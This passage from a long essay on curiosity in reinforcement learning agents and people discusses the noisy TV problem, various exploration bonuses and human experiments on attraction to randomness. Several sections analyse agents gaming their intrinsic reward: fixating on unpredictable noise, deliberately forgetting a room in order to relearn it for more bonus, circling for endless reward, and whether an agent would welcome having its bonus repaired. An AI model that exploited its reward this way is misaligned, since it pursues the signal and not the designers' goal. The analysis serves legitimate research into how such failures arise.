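The last column of the table also suggests that time spent on noisy cells doesn't fully explain why some methods failed. Bhaskara and Wang say that visit counts did badly because the agent kept spending time on those cells. But this agent spent more of its time in the learnable half than the randomly moving agent did, both early and late in training, and still finished with more than twice the error. The table-based critic spent about as much time there near the end as one-step progress did, yet its error was a third lower. The final error must also depend on which cells the agent visits and in what order, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

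### Estimating noise, explaining it afterwards and tracking beliefs

Several earlier methods tried to remove the reward for noise without measuring progress. One, by Mavor-Parker and colleagues, subtracts predicted variance. It worked well in their grid world, where an action that triggered noise hardly affected exploration. But they warn that the predicted variance may be unreliable in unfamiliar places, where a curious agent most needs it.

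The Atari game Bank Heist, in which a getaway car drives around mazes robbing banks, contains a natural noisy TV. Whenever the car leaves a maze and returns, the banks reappear in random places. An agent rewarded for prediction error in action-based features kept leaving and re-entering the maze while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also couldn't predict. Subtracting the predicted variance from the reward made the agent explore more of the maze but lowered its score, because the stuck agent had sometimes earned points when banks reappeared under its car.

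*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) rewards an agent for outcomes it can't explain in hindsight, rather than for those it couldn't predict. The paper gives the example of losing a bet that a hidden die will show a 6. Nobody could have predicted the loss, but someone who knows the game can work out afterwards that the die showed 1 to 5, which explains the loss.

To do this, they give the world model an extra input, Z, which another network computes after seeing the outcome. The bonus has two parts:

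bonus = (error in reconstructing the outcome with the help of Z) / λ + (how much Z depends on the situation and action)

The number λ sets the balance between the two parts. Without the second part, Z could copy every outcome, and the agent would never be curious. On the 200-pixel screen, Z can copy the random picture without raising the second part, because the picture has nothing to do with where the agent is or what it does. In a learnable room, the picture depends on where the agent is, so copying it into Z would raise the second part. Once the world model has learned the room, it can reconstruct the picture without a copy in Z, and both parts fall to zero.

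Jarrett and colleagues added this to BYOL-Explore, a strong prediction-error method. In a maze where doing nothing filled the view with random pixels, the original agent kept doing nothing, while the new one explored as well as it had without noise. They also tested both on a version of Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeated the agent's last action instead of carrying out its new one. With no reward from the game, the original made almost no progress and the new version explored most of the rooms. The new version also scored far better in Bank Heist, but the score there is a poor measure of exploration because Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that getting stuck raised it.

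Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024), in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, rewarded changes in an agent's beliefs about its hidden state, a compact summary of its situation. The world model produces a probability distribution over part of this summary before each observation and another after it. The bonus is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which measures how much the observation changed the distribution. Training rewards the model for predicting the next observation and penalises it for large changes between the two distributions. Random colours that vanish a moment later don't help predict the next observation, so training discourages the model from including them in its summary.

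In one experiment, simulated ducks, which saw the world in images of 8 by 8 pixels, were trained to choose between two exits from a maze. The nearby exit always gave a reward of 1. The farther exit gave 0 or 10 with equal probability, so it was better on average. When the walls near the first exit changed colour at random, ducks rewarded for prediction error found the better exit less often, and some went round in circles watching the walls. The changing walls didn't harm the performance of ducks rewarded for changes in belief.

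The result may not carry over to a TV with a remote control. If each press picks a random channel that stays on until the next press, knowing the current channel helps to predict the next image. A good model should therefore include the channel in its summary, and each press would change that summary unpredictably. The bonus of Tinker and colleagues would then reward channel-flipping, up to their limit of 1 per step.

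### What still goes wrong

All these methods need something beyond a world model and its error, such as a second network or a record of past errors. The extra computation can be modest. Hou and colleagues estimate that their method needs about as much computation as predicting the variance and much less than training several world models. A harder problem is that the extra part has to learn too, and until it does, the agent may waste time on noise or ignore something useful.

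The evidence also comes mostly from small worlds with obvious noise. Experimenters usually add pure static or unrelated photographs, but leaves in the wind move partly at random and partly in ways a good model could learn. Bhaskara and Wang have tested their critic only on the grid and say that its behaviour in more complex settings is unknown. Jarrett and colleagues covered ten Atari games in their broadest comparison, but with only one run per game.

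Forgetting could create a new source of endless reward. Suppose a world model learns a room perfectly, and training on other rooms then pushes its error there back up to 3.54. An agent rewarded for reducing error on each visit can earn another 3.54 by learning the room again. If it isn't penalised for forgetting, it could circle between the same few rooms forever. Bhaskara and Wang's original reward would penalise the forgetting, but the version they use is based only on the current observation.

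Even a perfect measure of progress can draw an agent to trivia, as the library of random digits would draw the Kullback–Leibler agent. Suppose the TV repeats a recording of 1,000 frames of static in a fixed order. The agent can learn the recording, so this isn't a noisy TV. If the bonus is the fall in error, each frame can earn the agent 7.07 in total, the same as the learnable room, so the whole recording can earn it as much as a thousand such rooms. Once the agent knew every frame, a new recording would give it a reason to stay. Bhaskara and Wang's grid rewards much the same thing, since the patterns in its learnable half are also arbitrary arrangements of black and white pixels, and the most successful agent is the one that memorises them best.

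## Whether rewarding progress changes what the agent wants

An agent rewarded for learning progress gets little reward from static, so it tends to leave a noisy TV and go where it can learn. An agent that wanted knowledge would do the same. Whether the agent's desire has changed along with its behaviour depends partly on what it wanted before it was rewarded for progress.

### Three readings of the repair

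Suppose a designer takes the maze agent, whose bonus is prediction error, and starts rewarding it for learning progress instead.

On the replacement reading, the agent wanted failed predictions at first and wants to learn once progress is rewarded. The reward theory of desire supports this reading because it defines a desire by what produces the learning signal, and a failed prediction no longer produces one by itself. Schmidhuber (2008) takes a similar view in *Driven by Compression Progress*. He treats the formula for the bonus as a statement of the agent's goal and leaves the learning algorithm to work out how to reach it, so changing the formula gives the agent a new goal.

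On the better-proxy reading, the agent wanted knowledge all along, and the designer has only given it a better way to detect knowledge. This reading fits theories that derive content from function, provided the bonus has the function of producing knowledge.

On the supply reading, the agent still wants the bonus, but the TV has stopped supplying it. Butlin comes closest to supporting this, with the claim that a reinforcement learner's actions serve the goal of greater reward.

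All three readings predict that the agent will eventually leave the TV, but they differ on whether it would welcome the repair. Suppose the agent could plan, understood both formulas and knew it could learn nothing from static. Under the old formula, staying at the 200-pixel screen is worth about 707. Under a bonus for the error that learning can still remove, the screen is worth nothing and a fresh room is worth about 14.

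| Reading | Wanted before | Wants afterwards | Would it have accepted the repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Failed predictions | Learning | No, it would lose its best source of failed predictions |
| Better proxy | Knowledge | Knowledge | Yes, it would learn more |
| Supply | The bonus | The bonus | No, its total would fall from 707 to about 14 |

This test can't be run on the maze agent, which doesn't plan and represents neither formula. But how it was repaired counts against the better-proxy reading, because the designer noticed and corrected the problem, while nothing in the agent had registered the TV as a mistake.

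### Forgetting a room in order to relearn it

Neural networks often lose old skills as they train on new material, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Never Forget* (2019) mapped the bonus of an agent with action-based features and found that the bonus rose suddenly on paths the agent had already explored. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) suggests that researchers usually overlook the problem because their agents start every episode in the same place.

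These agents forgot by accident, but a far-sighted agent might forget on purpose. Suppose it can reduce a room's error by 3.54, let the error rise again five steps later by training elsewhere, and relearn the room five steps after that. With a discount factor of 0.99, its total reward depends on how the bonus counts increases in error.

| What the bonus counts | Learn once and remember | Relearn every ten steps |
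|---|---|---|
| Improvements only | 3.54 | 37.0 |
| Improvements minus losses | 3.54 | 1.8 |
| Changes in either direction | 3.54 | 72.2 |

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar loophole in an older experiment. A bicycle-riding agent rewarded for moving towards a goal could collect reward forever by riding in small circles. The standard remedy is to give every state a score and reward the change in score, so that gains and losses around a circle cancel.

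As with the switch that stopped the world model from learning, an agent that wanted the bonus would forget the room whenever that increased the bonus, while one that wanted knowledge would have no reason to. If an agent rewarded for improvements alone learned to forget on purpose, the replacement reading would hold only if the agent's new desire was to learn rather than to know. Remembering the room would be weaker evidence, because when losses count against the agent, remembering also earns the larger bonus, so an agent that cared only about the bonus would remember too.

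Schmidhuber's formula counts losses in accuracy as well as gains. It compares the old and new versions of the model on everything the agent has observed so far. The agent therefore gets no reward for an improvement in today's room if the model loses as much accuracy on yesterday's.

In *CURIOUS*, Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018) deliberately count both gains and losses in skill. Their simulated robot arm chooses whether to practise reaching, pushing, lifting or stacking according to how fast its success rate at each is changing, so a declining skill gets as much practice as one improving at the same rate. The measure resembles the one in the last row of the table, but the program uses it only to divide up practice time, so a decline leads the arm to restore the skill. Training the arm to maximise the same measure could instead reward it for losing the skill.

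### Losing interest and knowing everything

An agent rewarded for progress leaves a room once it has learned the layout. This fits a desire to know the layout as well as a desire to learn. If Haziza is right that knowledge satisfies curiosity, we should expect a curious agent to lose interest once it knows. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) treats this loss of interest as a normal feature of curiosity about a particular thing. When the experimenters removed the feature from a simulated agent, it stayed at the first target it reached and never went on to another.

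An agent that knows everything is a harder case because it can't make progress. If it wanted to improve, it would get no more of what it wanted, but if it wanted to know, it would already have everything it wanted. Wanting to improve and wanting to know therefore seem to be different desires.

They may still lead to exactly the same choices. The following derivation is original here. Write K₀ for how much the agent knows at the start, as measured by some fixed test, and Kₜ for how much it knows after t steps. If the reward at each step is the change in K, the discounted total is

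Σ γᵗ (Kₜ₊₁ − Kₜ) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Kₜ₊₁ − K₀

The agent can't change its starting knowledge, K₀, and 1 − γ is a constant, so the plan with the most discounted progress is also the plan with the most discounted knowledge. An agent that already knows everything earns zero at every step if it is rewarded for progress and the maximum if it is rewarded for knowledge, but under either reward it would resist losing what it knows.

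This result holds only if losses in K count against the agent, which could otherwise gain from forgetting, and if the reward is the plain change in K. The remedy that Forbes and colleagues discuss multiplies the new score by γ before subtracting the old one, so the discounted total is −K₀ whatever the agent does. Such a bonus gives the agent no lasting reason to learn, and an agent with no other reward would be indifferent to learning. That suits their purpose, which is to speed up training without changing which behaviour is best.

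The last condition, a fixed test, is the hardest to meet, because most programs test an agent on its own observations. An agent rewarded for predicting these observations accurately would stay in Schmidhuber's dark room, where nothing changes, while one rewarded for improving its predictions would leave. Wanting accurate predictions is then different from wanting progress, and is a poor version of wanting to know.

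A better test would cover things the agent hasn't observed. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) ask whether an agent could use what it has seen to reproduce what it would have seen by acting differently. In their example, a machine has an alarm that will ring once or never. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine to find out whether the alarm will ever ring, or play with a display whose random digits and colours follow known odds. An agent that inspects can imitate the display by tossing coins, but an agent that plays can't reproduce the answer inspecting would have given, because however long the alarm stays silent, it may still ring later. Inspecting is therefore strictly more informative than playing. By the same standard, an agent learns very little by sitting in the dark.

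Viteri and colleagues also compare rewards for changes in belief, where wanting to learn can differ sharply from wanting to know. Suppose an agent gives each of two hypotheses a probability of 50%. One source would reveal the truth at once, moving each probability by 0.5, for a total change of 1. Another would move each probability by 0.05 at a time, with either direction equally likely, until one hypothesis reached 75%. That takes 25 moves on average, for a total change of 2.5. An agent rewarded for the size of its changes in belief would choose the slow source and end up less certain. An agent rewarded for information gain would choose the quick source, which provides 1 bit, over the slow one, which provides 0.19. An agent that pursued the first reward would be seeking changes in its beliefs, so it could hardly be said to want knowledge.

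### Quick wins and hard truths

Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, look for progress inside the world model instead of in its errors. Each observation produces a gradient, which specifies how training should adjust each of the network's parameters. Momentum is a running average of earlier gradients. To calculate the bonus, the program multiplies each parameter's new gradient by its momentum, ignores the sign, rescales the results and adds them up.

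A single pixel shows why this resists noise. If the model's guess starts at 0.5 and the pixel is always white, every observation pushes the guess up and the momentum builds. If a coin toss decides the colour instead, half the observations push the guess up and half push it down, so the momentum stays near zero and the bonus is small.

Blad and colleagues tested this on a program that learned to label small photographs and chose which group to study. When some groups had randomly changing labels, a prediction-error bonus drew the program to the noisiest group, while the new bonus led it to study all the groups about equally. They also tested the new bonus in mazes, the largest of which had six rooms. In that maze, an agent with a prediction-error bonus spent most of its time turning around, because each turn revealed something it couldn't predict. With the new bonus, the agent reached the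 goal.

In another test, the labels were arbitrary but permanent, so a picture of a cat might always be labelled "dog". The new bonus led the program to start with the groups where the error was falling fastest and leave those where learning was slow until later. Overall, the program didn't learn faster than one that chose at random.

An agent that prefers quick rewards may still want to know things. Suppose it must choose between a piece of trivia worth 7.07 now and a difficult fact worth 14.14 after 100 steps of work. With a discount factor of 0.99, the difficult fact is worth only 5.2 today, so the agent picks the trivia. With a factor of 0.999, it is worth 12.8, so the agent picks the difficult fact. The agent's impatience explains the difference, and it could want knowledge in both cases, since trivia is knowledge too.

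Poor forecasting is another possible explanation. Blad and colleagues point out that a network's error can stay level for a long time and then fall abruptly. An agent that judged a problem by its recent progress would give up during the level stretch, which could be a mistake even if it wanted only progress.

### Could a bonus be about knowledge itself?

Blad and colleagues call learning progress "an abstract target rather than a defined quantity". They mean change in what the model has internalised, which may not show up in its errors. They regard prediction error, the change in that error and their own measure as proxies for this target. They accept that their measure rewards memorising arbitrary labels, but attribute this to the target rather than to a defect in the measure.

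This seems to favour the better-proxy reading, in which each new bonus more closely approximates the same target. But that target is the researchers', and the agent still doesn't compare its bonus with it.

There is also a general argument that no bonus could reward knowledge itself. A program can compute a bonus only from what is available to it, such as observations, predictions and parameters, so any formula could give a high bonus in some situations where the agent learns nothing about the world. For example, a network whose parameters kept drifting in one direction could earn the gradient-momentum bonus without predicting anything better.

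This argument would also apply to thirst, which depends on a signal that can mislead, but we don't conclude that a thirsty animal wants only the signal. A better question is whether the agent can treat its bonus as a fallible sign of something else.

Suppose an agent used the gradient-momentum bonus but regularly tested its world model on observations it had kept out of training. When the bonus was high but the tests showed no improvement, the agent would learn to give the bonus less weight. The tests could also be misleading, but the agent could correct them with further tests. On Buckner's theory, the agent's estimate of progress would then be about real improvement in its predictions, because its corrections help it track that improvement. Improvement in prediction is still narrower than knowledge in general, but much closer to it than a bonus the agent never checks. The better-proxy reading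 would also be right for this agent, since the agent would be improving its own proxy.

### The requirements in "Sampling Is Not Curiosity"

Amayuelas and colleagues identify four elements that recur in research on artificial curiosity. The agent has a model that predicts its environment, updates the model as it interacts, gets a reward based on the model's improvement, and chooses actions in relation to that reward.

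When they adapt these ingredients to agents built on language models, they add that improvements must outlast the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. An agent with open-ended curiosity must also choose for itself what to investigate.

Many systems described as curious or exploratory aren't fully curious. Some earn a "curiosity" bonus when their own text is unusual, which doesn't indicate how the environment will respond. Reflexion stores notes on its past failures and Voyager stores useful pieces of code, but neither scores its predictions about the environment, so neither can choose actions that would improve them. The AI Scientist generates hypotheses and runs experiments within a framework that people have set, so it isn't curious in the open-ended sense.

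WorldLLM does better, and Amayuelas and colleagues count it as meeting all the requirements except choosing its own subject. It keeps hypotheses about its environment in ordinary language, revises them based on what happens, and chooses actions to earn an intrinsic reward. The most successful reward was prediction error. A reward based on learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate.

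A language model's predictions already improve as its context fills up, and Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may count as predicting and updating. But this doesn't make the model choose actions in order to learn, and it loses the improvement when the text leaves its context.

An agent could meet the four requirements without having a desire to know. If prediction error counts as a reward for expected improvement, as it does for WorldLLM, the maze agent comes close to meeting them even while it stares at static. If only actual improvement counts, an agent could still meet them while forgetting rooms in order to relearn them. Also requiring the agent to retain what it learns helps, but a designer could satisfy that by giving it a memory it can't erase. To show a desire to know, the agent would have to protect its knowledge even when losing it would bring more reward. Amayuelas and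 colleagues make a weaker claim, since they define curiosity as a kind of computation.

They do propose a useful test. Among actions that are about equally good for the task, a curious agent should prefer the more informative one, and the preference should disappear when experimenters remove the intrinsic reward.

### Changing the bonus midway

In a swap test, experimenters would train an agent on prediction error until it settled at the TV, then reward it only for error that learning can still remove. The bonus at the TV would drop from 7.07 to zero, while a fresh room would still be worth about 14. If the TV's value adjusted as slowly as it did when the screen turned grey, it would take about 3,900 visits to fall from 707 to 14. That gives a baseline for how long the agent should keep pursuing the TV after the swap.

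| After the swap | Where the desire seems to lie |
|---|---|
| The agent leaves before visiting the TV again | In the formula, which it uses to plan |
| It leaves after about 3,900 visits | In its learned values |
| Its values favour the rooms, but it keeps visiting the TV | In the policy, as a habit |

In a similar test called outcome devaluation, psychologists make an outcome less attractive and see whether an animal or person keeps working for it. According to *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026), habits often survive the change after long training, whereas goal-directed behaviour stops. Researchers have often equated habits with learning that uses no world model, but *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that some now attribute them to repetition instead. The number of times the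 agent had pressed the TV's button might therefore matter, as well as the value of pressing it.

Three experiments suggest what swapping the bonus might do, although none swapped one curiosity bonus for another. In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2026) trained agents with a "drug" tile whose reward never wore off, much like the bonus from static. With further training, agents that kept this reward spent 68% of their time on the tile, and agents that lost it spent none. Avoidance lasted longer than this attraction. Agents trained to avoid a risky route took it only 20% of the time after the penalty was removed, because they rarely tried it and so had little chance to learn that the penalty was gone. When Prasad temporarily penalised the safe route, they took the formerly risky one 93% of the time.

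An agent that keeps returning to the TV will find that the bonus is gone, so its fixation should fade as the drug habit did. Its neglect of other places could last longer, because if it has learned to avoid part of the building, it might never discover that there is now more reward there than at the TV.

An agent can also stay attracted to features of an old goal after it is trained on a new one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents for three million steps to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them for another three million to reach a different object. When the agents later had to choose between pairs of objects, they still valued features of their first goal, even features the second goal lacked. A curious agent might likewise give up its old TV but still head for flickering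 screens in a new building.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that many agents that plan don't switch at once when rewards change. Their agents learned that one destination gave a reward of 4 and another gave 2. The experimenters then cut the first reward to 1, but let the agents experience the change only near that destination. An agent without a world model kept heading there. Of three simple planners, only one learned to go to the second destination. It updated its values for places chosen at random, so the change also affected its values for distant places. PlaNet and DreamerV2, two planners built from neural networks, adapted poorly. A planner that stayed at the TV after the swap might therefore have failed to work out the consequences of the change, so its staying would be weak evidence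 of what it wanted.

The swap test is better for finding where the agent's desire lies than for finding what it desires. As with the grey screen, the agent's remaining visits to the TV are mistakes if its desire lies in the formula, but not if it lies in the learned values. Either result is compatible with the supply reading, on which the agent wanted the bonus throughout. Neither would support the better-proxy reading, because the experimenters make the correction, not the agent. To support that reading, we would need an agent that gave up its error bonus on its own after finding that it had learned nothing from static.

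## Whether people are captured by noise, and what their behaviour shows

Most people soon stop watching static, and Nagel and Schmidhuber both treat a screen of white noise as boring. If people leave noise because it teaches them nothing, that would be good evidence that natural curiosity aims at knowledge. But static that nobody controls is an easy test, since even an agent rewarded for prediction error ignored it in Doom when it had action-based features. A better way to compare people with the maze agent would be to give them something like its remote control.

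### Fifty random images

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*. Participants saw an image on a screen with three grey disks below it, and clicking a disk took them to another image. The images formed a hidden network of 61 places. Six places lay on the route to a prize, two were traps, and three were prizes. The other 50 made up a random region with no prize.

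The entrance to the random region was at the fourth image on the route, where one disk led to any of the 50 images at random. Inside the region, two disks led to another random image, and the third always led back to the route. Clicking the first two was much like flipping through a TV with 50 channels. To make sure everyone entered the region at least once, the experimenters put the entrance under whichever disk a participant first clicked at the fourth image.

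Participants had to complete five rounds, each of which ended when they found a prize. They knew that the three prizes were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Everyone found the same prize every time, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million. The experimenters chose the value of this prize at random for each participant. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 found 2 francs each time, 19 found 3 and 17 found 4.

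In the first round, the share of time people spent in the random region rose by about 14 percentage points from the first half to the second, while the share spent in the traps fell by about as much. In the later rounds, people with a smaller prize took longer to return to it and spent more of their time in the random region. The 2-franc group searched for about as long in the fifth round as in the second, though the evidence for no trend is only moderate. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random region, even after finding the best prize.

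### The hope of a better prize

The 2-franc group may have been looking for money. Someone who collected 2 francs in every round earned 10 francs, but finding the 4-franc prize in each of the last four rounds would have raised the total to 18. The random region was a reasonable place to look. Modirshanechi and colleagues call the continued search economically rational, although they think the group searched too much among the random images.

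Hope of a better prize should also fade when a long search fails to find one. In the supplement to their paper, Modirshanechi and colleagues show that a simulated agent driven only by this hope eventually gives up. The group's steady search is therefore evidence against hope being their only motive. But people may give up more slowly than the simulated agent, especially when the experimenters have told them that better prizes exist.

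Members of the 4-franc group had no hope of earning more than the 20 francs they got by collecting the known prize five times. Their visits to the random images are therefore the best evidence in the experiment that such images attract people for reasons other than money.

Some of these visits may have been accidental. A person who clicked at random at the fourth image would enter the region one time in three and then need three clicks, on average, to get out. Detours also had no penalty except lost time. However, the researchers excluded three of the original 20 people in this group for apparent inattention, because they took more than three times the group's average number of steps. If these three were the people most attracted to the random images, the results understate the effect.

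Even so, all 57 people left the random region and completed the task. The experiment shows lasting distraction, which is milder than noise fixation.

### What the participants knew

People might also have lingered because they were lost. To check, the researchers ended the experiment by asking participants to draw the connections between the eight images from the route and the traps, one image from the random region and one new image. At least 75% of participants drew each link from the traps to the last image before the prize, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path.

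The researchers scored each map as the share of the 13 real links that the participant drew minus the share of the 24 possible false ones. Guessing would score about 0 and a perfect map 1. The 2-franc group averaged 0.56, the 3-franc group 0.51 and the 4-franc group 0.44. Most people therefore knew the way to the prize fairly well, including those who had nothing to gain by leaving it.

The maps are weaker evidence that people knew the region was random. Only 28% of participants linked the fourth image to the one from the random region, though nobody linked it to the new image. Half of those who drew the correct link had never gone directly from one image to the other. They had apparently worked out that the fourth image led to a group of images, which comes close to understanding that the next image was random. But the maps didn't directly measure that understanding, and the instructions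 left open whether the network contained any randomness. Some people in the 4-franc group plausibly knew the region was random and still returned, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

### Novelty, surprise or information gain

The researchers compared four models of how people chose. In one, people seek only money. In the other three, they also seek novelty, surprise or information gain, respectively. The researchers fitted each model to two-thirds of the participants and tested how well it predicted the choices of the rest. The novelty model best described most participants and also ranked first within each prize group. The information gain model ranked second overall. The novelty model correctly predicted more than 40% of choices in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

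This may seem odd, because the novelty of a TV with 30 channels should wear off once the viewer has seen every channel many times. But these researchers measured novelty by an image's share of all visits so far:

novelty = −log(share of visits)

Suppose a person splits their visits equally between the 50 random images and the eight other images outside the prizes, spreading them evenly within each set. Each random image then gets 1% of all visits, and each of the others 6.25%. These shares are the same after 200 visits as after 2,000, so the random images stay relatively novel. The table uses natural logarithms and assumes the person has learned how the network works.

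| Bonus | Random image, reached from another | Image on the route, reached from the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Surprise | 3.9 | 0 |
| Information gain | Near 0 | Near 0 |

People seeking novelty or surprise would keep returning to the random region, while people seeking information gain would not. The continued visits are therefore evidence against a pure desire for information gain, but they don't show whether people wanted novelty or surprise. Distinguishing between those two depends on how well the models fitted thousands of individual choices. "Novelty" is a slightly misleading name for what the best model rewards, because after 2,000 visits the person in this example would have seen each random image 20 times and would hardly call it new.

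Modirshanechi and colleagues describe their models, which had up to about 30 adjustable parameters, as ways to summarise the data rather than as theories of how people think. They say they can't be confident that the novelty model reflects what went on in people's minds. They also stress that their task resembled changing channels or scrolling through social media videos more than watching static. People could find static boring and still behave as these participants did.

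### People who notice when they are learning

Other evidence suggests that people track their own progress, which should help them to leave noise. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) analysed data from 382 people who played an online guessing game. Players guessed which of two foods each cartoon monster liked. In three of the four families of monsters, the monster's appearance determined the answer, by rules of increasing difficulty, and in the fourth the answer was random.

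After 15 practice guesses on each family, players made 250 guesses, choosing a family each time. The researchers let 186 people choose as they liked. They asked the other 196 to learn as much as possible about all four families and told them to expect a test.

| Family | Share of guesses, free choice | Share of guesses, asked to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest rule | 33.0% | 20.6% |
| Second rule | 21.4% | 19.3% |
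| Hardest rule | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Random | 23.4% | 36.9% |

People spent more time on noise when they were trying to learn, which makes sense because they kept getting the random family wrong and nobody had told them it had no rule. Time spent on noise is therefore easy to misread, since a person who wants knowledge may spend longer on it than one who doesn't care. The players' behaviour fits the view that someone seeking knowledge can mistake noise for something to learn.

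The researchers then modelled each person's choices using two quantities, the recent success rate with each family and the recent change in that rate. In each group, a model with both quantities described more than 70% of people better than a model with only one. Some players mostly followed their progress, while others mostly chose families with low success rates. The players who followed their progress were less drawn to the random family, and 64% of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the others.

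However, the researchers' measure of progress would not fully protect anyone from noise. It compares the success rate in the first 10 of the last 15 guesses with the rate in the last 9, and counts a fall as much as a rise. When a player is purely guessing, chance alone makes these rates differ by about 14 percentage points on average, while for a family the player has mastered, the rates are the same. Someone who followed this measure exactly would therefore prefer the random family to a mastered one. People may track their progress in a better way, but we can't tell how from the experiment.

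### Turning away from too much surprise

People also have reasons to leave static that don't depend on whether they are learning. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 seven- and eight-month-old infants animations in which a box opened repeatedly and sometimes revealed a toy. Each animation stopped when the infant looked away for a second. The researchers calculated the surprisal of every event for an ideal learner that had seen the same events as the infant.

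Infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising, and least likely when its surprisal was about 1.25 bits. An event one standard deviation from the average surprisal raised the chance of looking away by only 5%. In a second experiment, with 30 infants and three boxes, the increase was 43% when the calculation took account of which toy had appeared just before. The researchers don't claim that a preference for moderately surprising events alone guides infants' attention.

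A preference for middling surprisal would protect infants from some kinds of noise but not others, because it depends on how surprising an event is rather than on whether they can learn to predict it. Each frame of the 200-pixel screen has a surprisal of 200 bits, so an infant with this preference should look away. But if a box reveals its toy at random on half of its openings, each opening has a surprisal of about 1 bit, which is close to the level the infants preferred, even though the next opening can never become more predictable.

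Adults sometimes avoid uncertainty too, as Abir and colleagues found in *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*. They asked 194 people to play up to 22 rounds of a card game. Each round had four tables, and each table had two decks with cards in two colours. Players had to learn which deck at each table had more cards of a given colour. On every turn, they chose between two of the tables and turned over one card. The turns ended at an unpredictable point, and players then earned $0.25 for each table they got right.

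Players usually chose the table they were less sure about. But when their total uncertainty about the two tables was above 1.28 nats (about 1.85 bits), they preferred the one they knew better. This happened on about 22% of turns. The researchers explain this as a way of saving mental effort. Players who avoided high uncertainty more tended to learn well, because they also sought out uncertainty more at other times. Among players who sought it equally, those who avoided high uncertainty more did worse on the test.

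The game wasn't a noisy TV, since players could learn the mix of colours in each deck. But it suggests that people might also turn away from static because they find so much uncertainty tiring, without having worked out that there is nothing to learn. Boredom with static is therefore weaker evidence of a desire for knowledge than it seems.

### Pens that might give a shock

Uncertainty can also attract people when they expect resolving it to hurt. Hsee and Ruan (2016), in *The Pandora Effect*, reported four experiments in which people exposed themselves to unpleasant things for no apparent benefit. Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good* describes one of them, in which students waited in a room with a pile of pens, half of which gave an electric shock when clicked. The researchers told 27 students which pens were rigged and told another 27 only that some were. The second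 group clicked more pens and got more shocks.

In another version, which Nagel discusses, each person had four minutes alone with 30 pens. The ten with red stickers always gave a shock, the ten with green stickers never did, and the ten with yellow stickers were a mixture. People clicked an average of 4.16 yellow pens, 1.69 green ones and 1.03 red ones. If they had only wanted variety, they could have alternated between red and green.

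Nagel asks why people find these pens tempting when they feel no constant urge to flip coins. Her answer is the same as for unfamiliar objects in general. Unlike a coin flip, a click reveals something lasting, in this case whether the pen gives a shock.

If Nagel is right, the pens aren't a noisy TV. Suppose each yellow pen is equally likely to be live or dead. Ten pens then hold 10 bits of information, and someone who has clicked each one once has nothing more to find out. The average person in the experiment stopped well before that. The experiment therefore shows that people will accept pain to resolve uncertainty, but not that they will accept it for endless randomness. A closer match would be a pen that was randomly live or dead on each click.

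The experiments also suggest that people don't always enjoy satisfying their curiosity. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us*, people who faced uncertainty and acted to resolve it felt worse overall than people who faced none. This resembles the gap between wanting and liking in addiction, though feeling worse after a shock doesn't show that the desire was a compulsion.

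### One desire or several

The 4-franc group is the hardest case for the claim that natural curiosity aims only at knowledge. Someone who had found the best prize, knew the way back to it and understood that the other images came up at random would have little left to learn. If they still went back to the random region, something other than the pursuit of useful knowledge probably drew them there.

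A defender of the claim could say that these people wanted to know which image would come next, but then the maze agent could count as wanting knowledge too. The defender could also say that people hadn't realised the region was random and were still looking for a pattern, which the maps don't rule out.

A more promising reply is that people had several motives at once, only one of which was the desire for knowledge. *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Curiosity*, a review by Kidd and Hayden (2015), describes the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's distinction between specific curiosity, the desire for a particular piece of information, and diversive curiosity, a general desire for stimulation, such as when someone is bored. Clicking through random images could satisfy diversive curiosity without satisfying specific curiosity. Kidd and Hayden also warn that behaviour can be hard to interpret. If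 a child chooses a risky door over a safe one, an observer can't easily tell whether the child is curious or just likes risk.

Other experiments support the idea of mixed motives. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people stayed longer in an environment when they were learning more there. How much people expected to learn and how new a place looked both influenced where they chose to go next. In a later study, *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), Poli, Meyer and colleagues found the same two influences in 102 children playing a touchscreen game.

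These motives could still serve a single purpose. Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, argue that a rational agent should explore whatever most increases the usefulness of its knowledge. Depending on how the environment works, that may be the least familiar thing or something the agent already partly understands. A taste for novelty could therefore be a good way to gain useful knowledge in most places but a bad one in a region of random images. But as with thirst, the purpose of the taste need not be what people want when they act on it.

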